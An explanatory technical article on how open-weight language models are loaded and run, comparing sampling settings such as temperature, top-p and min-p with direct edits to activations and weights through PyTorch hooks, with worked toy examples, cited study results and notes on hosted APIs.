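# Inspecting and steering a language model's internals through its loading code, compared with sampling settings

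## What is loaded when a language model starts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A surrounding program uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

People who run a language model can control its output in two ways. They can change sampling settings, such as temperature, which govern how the program picks a token from the network's final scores. They can also work on the network itself by reading the numbers it computes between the input and the scores, replacing some of them during a run, or overwriting the numbers it learned in training. This second approach requires access to the model's files, so people outside the companies that build models mostly use it on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It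 also requires some knowledge of what a program does when it opens those files.

### The files

A downloaded model is a folder. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, also maintains Transformers, a Python library for running them. In the layout that Transformers expects, the folder usually contains:

- `config.json`, which describes the network's shape: how many layers it has, how large its vocabulary is, which nonlinear function it uses.
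- Tokenizer files, which hold the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens. Each token has a number.
- One or more `.safetensors` files with the weights, the numbers learned in training. They make up nearly all of the download, and they stay the same from one input to the next.
- `generation_config.json`, which holds default sampling settings if the publisher has chosen any.

The weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents the safetensors file format. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header. The header is readable text that lists every tensor by name, with its number format, its shape and the positions where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers. A program can therefore list a model's tensors, or fetch a single one, without reading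 the whole file.

Opening a file in the older pickle format could run arbitrary code on the machine. A safetensors file has no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, which makes it safer to open but also means that it doesn't specify the model's computation. The file records that a tensor named `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` exists and has a certain shape. The loading code alone determines which vectors that tensor multiplies and at what point.

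A large model's tensors are spread over several files, and an index maps each tensor's name to the file that holds it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Loading models*, 29 gigabytes of weights fill six files, with the input matrix in the first and the output matrix in the last.

### From files to a tree of modules

Loading code builds the network from its configuration, fills in the weights and returns an object whose parts a program can access. In the Transformers library, one call to `from_pretrained()` does all of this. The library reads the configuration to find the model's architecture, which is its layers and operations without any particular weights. A Python file for that architecture defines the layers and the arithmetic inside each one, and the configuration supplies the sizes. The loading code then copies in the trained weights.

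A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies about 140 gigabytes, and a loader that first fills the network with random numbers needs twice that much memory, as *Transformers Compendium* (2026) explains. The Transformers library avoids the second copy by building an empty skeleton, in which each slot records only the shape and number format of its tensor. The loader then reads the files and writes each stored tensor into the slot with the matching name.

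The tensors in a model's files do not always match those in the loaded model one to one. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model can contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The files may store each expert separately, while the loaded model combines them in one tensor. Hugging Face describes a conversion step that renames and merges the experts' weights during loading, so someone who searches the loaded model for an expert's weights by their name in the file may not find them.

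Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into scores at the output. The matrix has two names, but the weights file often contains only one copy, and the loading code points both names at it. Overwriting numbers in that matrix changes both the input and output layers.

Options passed to the loading call can also change the weights. An example in Hugging Face's *Text generation* stores each of Mistral 7B's about seven billion weights in four bits to save memory. Rounding the weights this way also shifts the scores slightly.

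Some models come with their own Python file defining the architecture. Transformers runs this file only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`, because it could contain malicious code. Whether the definition comes with the model or with Transformers, it is ordinary source code that users can read, rewrite or attach their own code to.

The object that `from_pretrained()` returns is a module of PyTorch, the library that does the model's arithmetic. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes a module as a combination of stored numbers and a function, `forward()`, that computes an output from an input. Modules can contain other modules, so a whole network forms a tree. Each part's full name joins the names along its branch with dots. For example, if a network contains a module `net`, which contains a layer `l0`, the layer's full name is `net.l0`.

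*Generative Pre-Trained Transformers (GPT)*, a tutorial chapter, includes a printout of this tree for the small version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its main parts are these:

| Name in the loaded object | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `transformer.wte` | embedding: one vector per token in the vocabulary | 50,257 × 768 |
| `transformer.wpe` | one vector per position in the text | 1,024 × 768 |
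| `transformer.h` | twelve blocks, each with an attention part (`attn`) and a feed-forward part (`mlp`) | vectors of 768 numbers in and out |
| `transformer.ln_f` | final normalisation | 768 |
| `lm_head` | unembedding: turns the last vector into scores | 768 in, 50,257 out |

A program reaches the feed-forward part of the sixth block with `model.transformer.h[5].mlp`, since the blocks are numbered from zero. Other architectures use different names for much the same arrangement.

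### One token's path through the network

The tutorial's prompt is "It was the best of times, it was the". The tokenizer splits it into ten tokens and passes their ID numbers to the network. For each token, the network looks up the matching row of the embedding and, in GPT-2, adds the vector for that position in the text. This produces ten vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the first activations of the run. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while it processes a particular input.

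From here on, each position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes out the whole computation, and a single block comes down to two steps, with h standing for the residual stream:

```
h ← h + attention(norm(h))
h ← h + feedforward(norm(h))
```

The normalisation in both lines subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It works on a copy, so it does not rescale the stream itself.

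Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each normalised vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each position, the head takes the inner product of the query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, while a mask excludes later positions. It divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Each attention part runs several heads at once and combines their outputs with one more matrix.

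The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that makes it about four times longer, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length.

Each part only adds to the stream, so the vector that leaves GPT-2's last block is the sum of 26 vectors: the token's embedding, the position vector, and the outputs of twelve attention parts and twelve feed-forward parts. If someone adds another vector halfway through the blocks, it also becomes part of the final sum, but the later layers take it as input too, so their outputs may change.

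After a final normalisation the unembedding takes over. This last matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the inner product of that row with the final vector. The scores are the logits. GPT-2 produces 50,257 of them for each of the ten positions, and those at the last position concern the next token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

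The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Aboulalaâ stresses that the text and the weights fully determine the logits, and that randomness enters only when a program chooses a token. Sampling settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p first reshape or trim the probabilities, and the program then draws a token. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The piece the dart hits determines the next token.

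Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. Hugging Face Transformers uses it by default unless the model's own settings specify another method. For the tutorial's prompt, the top token is "worst".

The program appends the chosen token to the text, which is now eleven tokens long, and the network runs again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. Because of the mask, the vectors at earlier positions do not change between passes, so generation code normally stores their keys and values and processes only the newest position.

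### Three places to influence the result

The most familiar way to change a model's output is to change its input text. A different question or set of instructions gives the network different tokens, and so different activations and logits. A chat model also expects its prompt to follow a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks which words come from the user and which from standing instructions. Hugging Face warns that the model's answers can suffer if the prompt arrives as one plain string.

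A program with access to the model's modules can also read an activation inside the model, replace it, or change the weights that produce it. It can write any numbers into the residual stream, whereas a prompt can produce only activations that result from some sequence of tokens.

Sampling comes last, after the network has computed the logits for this token. It affects the network only through the token it adds to the text for the next pass.

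In code, an intervention at the draw and one inside the network can look equally small. Each of these lines applies to a loaded GPT-2:

```
model.generate(**inputs, do_sample=True, temperature=0.7)
model.transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj.weight.data.zero_()
```

The first passes an argument to the generation function. The argument applies only to that call, and the temperature doesn't change the logits the network computes for a given text. The second changes the loaded object by setting the matrix at the end of the sixth feed-forward part to zero, so that part then adds the same fixed vector to the stream for every input. Every later call uses the altered network, whatever the sampling settings. The files on disk don't change, so reloading the model undoes the edit unless the program has saved the altered weights over the old ones. A hook, which is a function attached to one module that runs whenever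 the module does, can alter activations without changing the weights.

Default sampling settings are also stored on the loaded object, which blurs this contrast a little. Transformers reads them from `generation_config.json` and keeps them as `model.generation_config`; Hugging Face lists 1.0 as the default temperature if the file sets none. A program can change the default there, and the new value applies to every later call that does not override it. But no layer uses that value in its computation. The contrast depends on whether the logits for a given text change, regardless of how long a setting lasts.

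### A toy model

A model small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to compare these interventions number by number. It has three tokens in its vocabulary, "good", "fine" and "bad", and a residual stream of two numbers instead of GPT-2's 768. Suppose that the layers have done their work on some prompt and the last residual vector is h = (1, 0.5). The unembedding then gives:

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
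|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.51 |
| fine | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| bad | (0, 2) | 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.19 |

The third column adds up to 14.59, and dividing each entry by that total gives the probabilities. They don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. The first number in h counts towards "good", the second counts towards "bad", and both count equally towards "fine".

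The toy model leaves out the final normalisation. In a real network, that step rescales h before the unembedding, so the effect of changing one number in h depends on all the others. Without it, adding a vector to h changes each logit by exactly the inner product of that vector with the token's row in the unembedding matrix.

To sample a word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "good" if the number is below about 0.51, "fine" if it is between there and 0.81, and "bad" if it is higher, so a draw of 0.60 produces "fine". Greedy decoding always picks "good" because it is the most probable word.

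## What temperature, top-k and top-p can and cannot change

Sampling settings act only on the finished logits, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out exactly what they can change for a single token. Their effect on a whole answer is harder to analyse because each sampled token affects the ones after it.

### The formulas

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax step:

p(token) = exp(its logit ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

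A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. Programs usually treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding because they can't divide the logits by zero.

The other common settings are truncation rules, which delete some tokens. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

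- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking from the most probable token and stops once the collected probabilities reach p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the largest probability.

*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), explains the weakness in top-k that led to top-p. A fixed k cuts off good candidates when the model spreads its probability over many reasonable words, and lets in poor ones when the model is nearly certain. Top-p adjusts the number of candidates it keeps to the shape of the distribution.

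In the toy model, "good", "fine" and "bad" have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The settings change their probabilities as follows:

| Setting | good | fine | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Min-p of 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

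A top-p of 0.8 removes "bad" because the two most likely words already have a combined probability of 0.81. A min-p of 0.4 also removes it, because its probability is just below the cutoff of 0.4 × 0.51, or about 0.20.

The same temperature and top-p settings can give different results in different programs, because the result depends on which one the program applies first. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8, a program that applies temperature first gives the two leading words probabilities of 0.42 and 0.33. These total 0.75, which is below 0.8, so top-p also keeps "bad", with a probability of 0.25. A program that applies top-p first removes "bad", and temperature then gives the other two words 0.56 and 0.44.

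The order of temperature and truncation affects which tokens min-p keeps. A token's probability divided by the largest one equals exp(−gap ÷ T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. If temperature comes first, min-p with threshold m keeps tokens whose gap is at most T × ln(1/m). With the common value m = 0.05, this margin is about 3 logits at temperature 1 and 6 at temperature 2. If truncation comes first, the margin stays at about 3. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature does not change their ranking.

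### Limits at a single step

If two tokens have logits a and b, with a larger than b, the ratio of their probabilities after temperature is exp((a − b) ÷ T). The exponent is positive for every temperature above zero, so the ratio is always greater than 1, and temperature can change the size of the first token's lead but cannot reverse it. Top-k and top-p remove the lowest-ranked tokens and divide the remaining probabilities by the same total, which leaves their ratios unchanged, so no combination of these settings can make "fine" more probable than "good" in the toy model.

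Greedy decoding therefore gives the same text at every setting, even at a temperature of 5. It always picks the most probable token, and these settings neither change which token that is nor remove it. Top-k and top-p always keep at least that token, and min-p only removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the largest.

A token with a very low score is a subtler case, because a high temperature does make it more likely. If its logit is 20 below the leader's, it has about two billionths of the leader's probability at temperature 1 and about 14 percent of it at temperature 10. But every other low-scored token rises too. The token ranked r-th has at least r − 1 tokens that are as probable as itself or more so, and all the probabilities must add up to 1, so its own cannot exceed 1/r. At any temperature, the thousandth-ranked token appears at most once in a thousand draws on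 average. These settings cannot pick out one unlikely word and promote it. (A logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to one token's score, can.)

### One different token

These limits apply for a fixed input text. Choosing a different token changes the input to every later pass, so greedy decoding and sampling can produce different answers from the same network.

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, works through a word problem about buying football gear. After working out the price of a jersey and leggings, the model writes "So the cleats cost". Greedy decoding continues with 20, and the model reaches the correct total of 115. If the program draws 30 instead, the model continues with "30 - 20 = 10", uses the wrong price in the total and ends at 105.

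They measure this danger with a quantity called sampling risk. For a partial answer x, let R(x) be 1 if the model reaches the correct final answer by continuing greedily, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

risk(x) = R(x) − the average of R(x followed by v), where v is a randomly drawn next token

The risk of sampling a token, where greedy decoding would succeed, is the share of draws that lead to a wrong answer even when the rest is decoded greedily. If 30 percent of draws do so, the risk is 0.3. Troshin and colleagues took 100 problems that the model solved with greedy decoding and checked the positions where its top token was a whole number. At some of these positions, sampling tended to lead to a wrong answer. The risk was greater where the model spread its probability more widely, but a wide spread can also mean that several continuations are equally good, so the probabilities alone are not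 enough to tell whether sampling is risky.

Their method switches between greedy decoding and sampling from one token to the next. A small classifier uses the residual stream at every layer to predict whether sampling the next token is risky. If it predicts a risk, the program takes the top token. On three sets of mathematics problems, the method balanced accuracy and variety better than min-p, though the two differed little at temperatures of 0.5 and below. It looks like a sampling method from the outside, but it needs access to activations that an ordinary temperature setting doesn't use.

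### When temperature makes answers collapse

How much sampling reduces accuracy in practice depends heavily on the model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The first two are close to the usual defaults, which are 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B's own files, 0.8 in the inference engine llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. Each model answered 50 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test and 50 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature.

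When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48 percent to 38 and then to 10. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, scored 64, 61 and 65 percent at the same temperatures.

The fragile models stopped giving answers, rather than giving more wrong ones. At a temperature of 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B reached the 1,024-token limit on 86 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 11 percent at 0.7. La Rosa prints two of these outputs. Each opens with a sensible plan but turns partway through into a string of unrelated words that continues until the limit.

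The feedback between tokens helps to explain such a collapse, because small risks build up quickly over a long answer. Suppose that each draw has a 1 percent chance of landing on a token that derails the text. An answer of 212 tokens, the median length on GSM8K at temperature 0.7, would avoid such tokens 12 percent of the time, and an answer of 398 tokens, the median on MMLU-Pro, 2 percent of the time. In a real model the chance varies from token to token, but the results also show more trouble with longer answers. In a further test of three models at temperatures up to 2.0, each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. All three collapsed within that range, including two that had held up well at 1.3.

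Training after the base model also affects how many points a model loses. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. The software does not seem to cause the losses, since the most fragile model lost nearly as much when La Rosa ran it in Transformers at full precision as in llama.cpp.

Truncation restored accuracy in the models that collapsed and barely changed it in the others. This table shows percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro at temperature 1.3. It includes top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

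| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 54.0 | 61.6 |
| Temperature only | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Top-p 0.95 after temperature | 16.0 | 62.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 before temperature | 37.5 | 61.7 |
| Top-k 40 | 26.8 | 61.2 |
| Min-p 0.05 after temperature | 39.5 | 62.9 |
| Min-p 0.05 before temperature | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 48.8 | 61.5 |

Changing the order in which temperature and top-p are applied raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by more than 20 points. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main comparison.

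In 96 comparisons across six robust models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, truncation rules beat plain temperature sampling by at most 3.3 points. A true gain of up to 9 points cannot be ruled out, because a test of 50 questions is noisy. Hermes-3, for example, lost 11 points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 in one run and none in a repeat. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions came from the business category, but a second set drawn from all 14 categories reproduced the large drop in Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller drops in two other models.

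The models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and La Rosa switched off their extended reasoning. When he switched it on for Qwen3-8B in a check of 25 questions, the model lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, compared with about 3 in the main test. Longer outputs may therefore make a robust model more sensitive to temperature. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a higher temperature helps with writing stories or generating many varied attempts at a problem.

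For tasks with one correct answer, it makes sense to check the temperature before comparing truncation rules. Counting how many outputs hit the token limit or lack a final answer at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 is a way to do this without knowing the correct answers.

### Truncation that ignores temperature

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, propose a rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a steep drop near the top, which they call a semantic cliff. For the drop after the i-th token, the rule computes

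w(i) = (i-th logit − next logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit) ÷ i

and keeps every token down to the position with the largest w. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top of the list.

Temperature has no effect on w, because dividing all logits by T divides both the drop and the full range by T, so T cancels out. Top-nσ has the same property because temperature scales the standard deviation and the gaps equally.

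In the toy model both drops are 0.5 and the range is 1, so w is 0.5 after "good" and 0.25 after "fine". On its own, the rule would keep only "good". Min-k also has a fallback for flat distributions, which keeps at least 3 ÷ range tokens, rounded down. The toy range is so narrow that the fallback keeps all three words. With a real vocabulary, the range is normally far wider and the fallback has no effect.

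Temperature doesn't cancel out in the fallback. Ding and colleagues truncate first and apply temperature afterwards, so temperature doesn't change which tokens are kept. The same would be true of any truncation rule applied in that order, including top-p and min-p.

They tested the rule on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, one of the models that La Rosa later found fragile. Accuracy in percent was:

| Temperature | Top-k 20 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-nσ 1.0 | Min-k |
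|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 46.6 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 28.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73.8 | 74.8 |

The differences are large at temperatures that few people use and small at temperature 1. Qwen3-4B tolerated higher temperatures, as in La Rosa's tests. It still scored between 91 and 93 percent with all five rules at temperature 3.

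The top-k column shows that restricting sampling to a fixed set of tokens does not by itself preserve accuracy. Top-k of 20 keeps the same 20 tokens at every temperature, but its accuracy falls to zero because at temperature 10 the program draws almost evenly from all of them. Min-k and top-nσ can stay accurate at that temperature only if they usually leave very few tokens to choose from. In that case, a high temperature adds less variety than one would expect from its value.

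Four human raters compared 200 pairs of open-ended texts generated with Min-k and top-nσ. They preferred Min-k in 75 pairs and top-nσ in 67, with 58 ties, a difference that was not statistically significant. Min-k slowed generation by only 3.7 percent relative to greedy decoding, compared with 3.5 percent for top-p.

### Sampling that improves on greedy decoding

In most of these results, sampling at best matches the accuracy of greedy decoding. But randomness may do more than add noise to a model's best answer. Wang and colleagues point out that greedy decoding does not always find the model's most probable answer, since a very probable continuation may follow a less probable first token.

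Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.3. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduces the chance of starting with B from 40 to 16 percent.

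Beam search, an older method, reduces the problem by extending several partial answers at once and choosing the one with the highest total probability. It finds more probable texts than greedy decoding, but they tend to be repetitive.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du raise the probability of each complete answer to a power and sample from the resulting distribution. In the example above, with a power of 4, the answer that starts with B comes up 61 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.25 applies the same power to each token separately, so it can't take into account what follows A or B.

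A real model has too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's program rewrites part of an answer from a randomly chosen point and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the old version or the new one. Repeating this many times brings the results closer to the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du reported that this method improved results on mathematics, programming and science questions almost as much as reinforcement learning, and sometimes more, without changing any weights.

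This method is the strongest counterexample to the idea that sampling only adds noise. It needs many extra passes through the network and access to the token probabilities, and no value of temperature, top-k or top-p reproduces it.

### Hosted models that no longer accept these settings

People who use a model through a company's servers can change only the settings the company accepts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have removed sampling settings from many of their recent models.

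OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove `temperature`, `top_p` and the options that return token probabilities from requests whenever the reasoning effort is anything other than `none`. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support `none`, so developers cannot set a temperature on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still allow it with reasoning turned off.

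The restriction began with earlier reasoning models. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists `temperature`, `top_p` and `logit_bias` among the unsupported parameters in its documentation covering o1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic withdrew the settings in stages, which its developers can follow in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026):

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 accepts `temperature` or `top_p`, but not both in one request |
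| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 launches with unspecified "API breaking changes" |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error for non-default `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k`, "same as on Claude Opus 4.7" |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 returns the same error |
| 20 August 2026 | Version 1.0 of the Python library drops all three parameters from its methods for sending messages |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error for all three |

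The April entry doesn't mention temperature, top-k or top-p, but the May entry shows that Opus 4.7 already rejected them. The release notes don't give a reason for withdrawing them, and some older models still accept them. In November, Anthropic warned that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if a request changes one of the three settings.

None of this affects a model that someone runs from its own files. That person's program receives the logits and can divide them, trim them or sample from them by any rule.

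### Effort settings

Both companies offer an effort setting, which influences how much a model reasons before and during its reply. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels: `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`. Most Claude models that support the setting default to `high`, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to `medium`. The setting affects all the tokens a model generates, including explanations and requests to outside tools. At lower levels, the model makes fewer and shorter requests.

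Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model on a low setting still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would on a higher one. The separate `max_tokens` setting puts a hard limit on length. Effort also doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply, so for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to ask for a shorter answer in the prompt.

OpenAI's levels run from `none` to `max`, though not every model has all of them. The company suggests `none` for voice applications and simple classification, `low` for drafting and data analysis, and `xhigh` for work such as security reviews. Higher levels usually take longer and cost more, since customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't see.

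Developers could once raise the temperature to get ten varied drafts, or lower it to 0 to get nearly the same answer every time. An effort level doesn't directly control how much answers vary. Raising it makes the work more thorough but takes more time and money, and the company still sets the rule for drawing each token.

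## Reaching a model's layers from the code that loads it

Someone who loads a model from its files can attach code to any of its modules. The code is short, but several common mistakes raise no error and still let the model produce plausible text.

### Loading files from strangers

Pickle files are dangerous because they store objects as instructions for rebuilding them, and these instructions can call functions with chosen arguments. An attacker can use this to run a shell command while the file loads, before the model has produced any tokens.

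Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` accepts only tensors and a short list of simple types by default. Passing `weights_only=False` removes that restriction, so a pickle file can run code as it loads. Safetensors files avoid this risk because they hold only data. With `use_safetensors=True`, `from_pretrained()` stops with an error if the only weights available are in a pickle file.

Safetensors protects only the weights. With `trust_remote_code` on, a Python file that comes with the model can do anything the user's account can. TransformerLens, a library for studying models' internals, leaves the option off by default, as Transformers does. It is safer to read the file before turning the option on, and to fix the version with `revision` so that the publisher can't replace the code later.

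Small files need the same care, because people often share probes and steering vectors (vectors that push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction) as `.pt` files, which `torch.save` writes with pickle.

### From the loaded object to one block

This code loads GPT-2 and lists its modules:

```
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
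tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)

for path, module in model.named_modules():
    print(path, type(module).__name__)
```

The list includes `transformer.h.5`, the sixth block. A forward hook on that block runs each time the block finishes, and receives the module, its inputs and its output. This one saves a copy of the output:

```
block = model.transformer.h[5]
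text = "It was the best of times, it was the"
saved = []

def read(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(h.detach().clone())

handle = block.register_forward_hook(read)
try:
    model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt"))
finally:
    handle.remove()

print(saved[0].shape)   # torch.Size([1, 10, 768])
```

The shape means one prompt, ten tokens and 768 numbers per token. `saved[0]` is the residual stream after the sixth block. The `clone()` call keeps a copy in case later code overwrites the original tensor.

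The `read` hook returns nothing, so the run continues unchanged. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the block's output. The next hook adds a vector at every position, multiplied by a steering strength α:

```
def add(vector, alpha):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        if isinstance(output, tuple):
            return (output[0] + alpha * vector,) + output[1:]
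        return output + alpha * vector
    return hook
```

A pre-hook does the same for a module's input. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) use one on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The truth is the". Their hook changes the input to the last matrix of one feed-forward block. At the final position, it sets three numbers in that long vector to 10, which makes "lie" the most probable next word instead of "truth". Sampling settings could produce "lie" only by chance.

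### Wrappers, rewritten classes and biases

Unlike a hook, which leaves the tree of modules unchanged, a wrapper replaces a block with a new module that contains the original block, calls it, and alters the result before returning it. Wrappers use only ordinary Python and are easy to follow, but they change the names of the block's weights. For example, `transformer.h.5.mlp.c_proj.weight` might become `transformer.h.5.module.mlp.c_proj.weight`, and code that looks for the old name no longer finds it. Some models also read attributes from their blocks, so the wrapper has to pass those attributes on.

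Hooks and wrappers can access only a module's inputs and outputs. If a module's `forward()` function computes three intermediate tensors and returns only the last, a hook can't reach the first two. Rewriting the class solves this because the user can add a line anywhere in the function, but the user then has to maintain a private copy of the model's code.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller rewrite that uses HookPoints, modules that copy their input and return it unchanged. Adding a HookPoint takes one line to create it inside the class and another to call it at the chosen point in `forward()`.

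A fixed addition may need no extra code during the run. The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector x by a matrix W and adding a bias b, a learned vector that is the same for every input. Adding αv to the result gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

so the program can add αv to the bias once:

```
model.transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj.bias.data += alpha * v
```

In GPT-2 the feed-forward part makes the block's last addition to the residual stream, so this line has the same effect as the `add` hook on that block. The change applies to every position and input, and it lasts until someone subtracts the vector or reloads the model. Many newer models, including Llama, have no bias there.

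### Checking that an edit does what it should

The simplest check is to set the steering strength to zero. The edited model should then produce exactly the same logits as the original:

```
def logits(text):
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt")).logits

base = logits(text)                 # before attaching anything
handle = block.register_forward_hook(add(v, 0.0))
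print(torch.equal(base, logits(text)))    # should print True
handle.remove()
```

Comparing logits is better than comparing sampled text, because two random draws can differ even when the network hasn't changed. If only text is available, greedy decoding removes the randomness.

Testing the edit at zero strength exposes code that replaces the output instead of adding to it, or that returns the wrong shape. But a hook that never runs or is attached to the wrong block also passes this test. A second test, at a strength above zero, catches these errors. PyTorch runs hooks in the order they were attached and passes each result to the next, so a `read` hook attached after the `add` hook records the edited stream. Subtracting the unedited stream from it should leave αv at the intended positions and zero everywhere else, apart from rounding.

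**Tuple outputs.** Some modules return a single tensor, and others return a tuple with the tensor as its first item. In nnsight, another library for working on internals, the current documentation describes a GPT-2 block's output as a plain tensor and an attention module's output as a tuple. Older versions of Transformers also returned a tuple from the block, so old examples often edit `output[0]`. On a plain tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch, so an in-place edit changes only that prompt and raises no error. Printing the output's type and shape before writing the hook avoids this, as does testing the edit on two prompts at once.

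The tokenizer adds padding tokens to shorter prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. If the padding is on the right, `h[:, -1]` selects the activations of a padding token for every prompt except the longest. Left padding puts the last real token at the end of each row, but it can shift the position numbers that GPT-2 uses when a program calls the model directly. An average over positions must exclude padding. A program can test for all of these errors by running one of the short prompts alone and comparing its activations with those from the batch.

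**Prompt and generated positions.** The hook sees different shapes during generation because the program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. With the ten-token prompt and 20 new tokens, it runs 20 times:

| Pass | Positions the hook receives | What `h[:, -1]` refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | last token of the prompt |
| 2 to 20 | 1 each | the token the program has just added |

The hook therefore receives 29 positions, although the finished text has 30 tokens, because the program never runs the network on the last token it samples. A hook that edits `h[:, 4:5]` changes the fifth position of the prompt in the first pass. In later passes that slice is empty, so the edit does nothing and raises no error. Printing `h.shape` on every call shows which positions an edit can reach.

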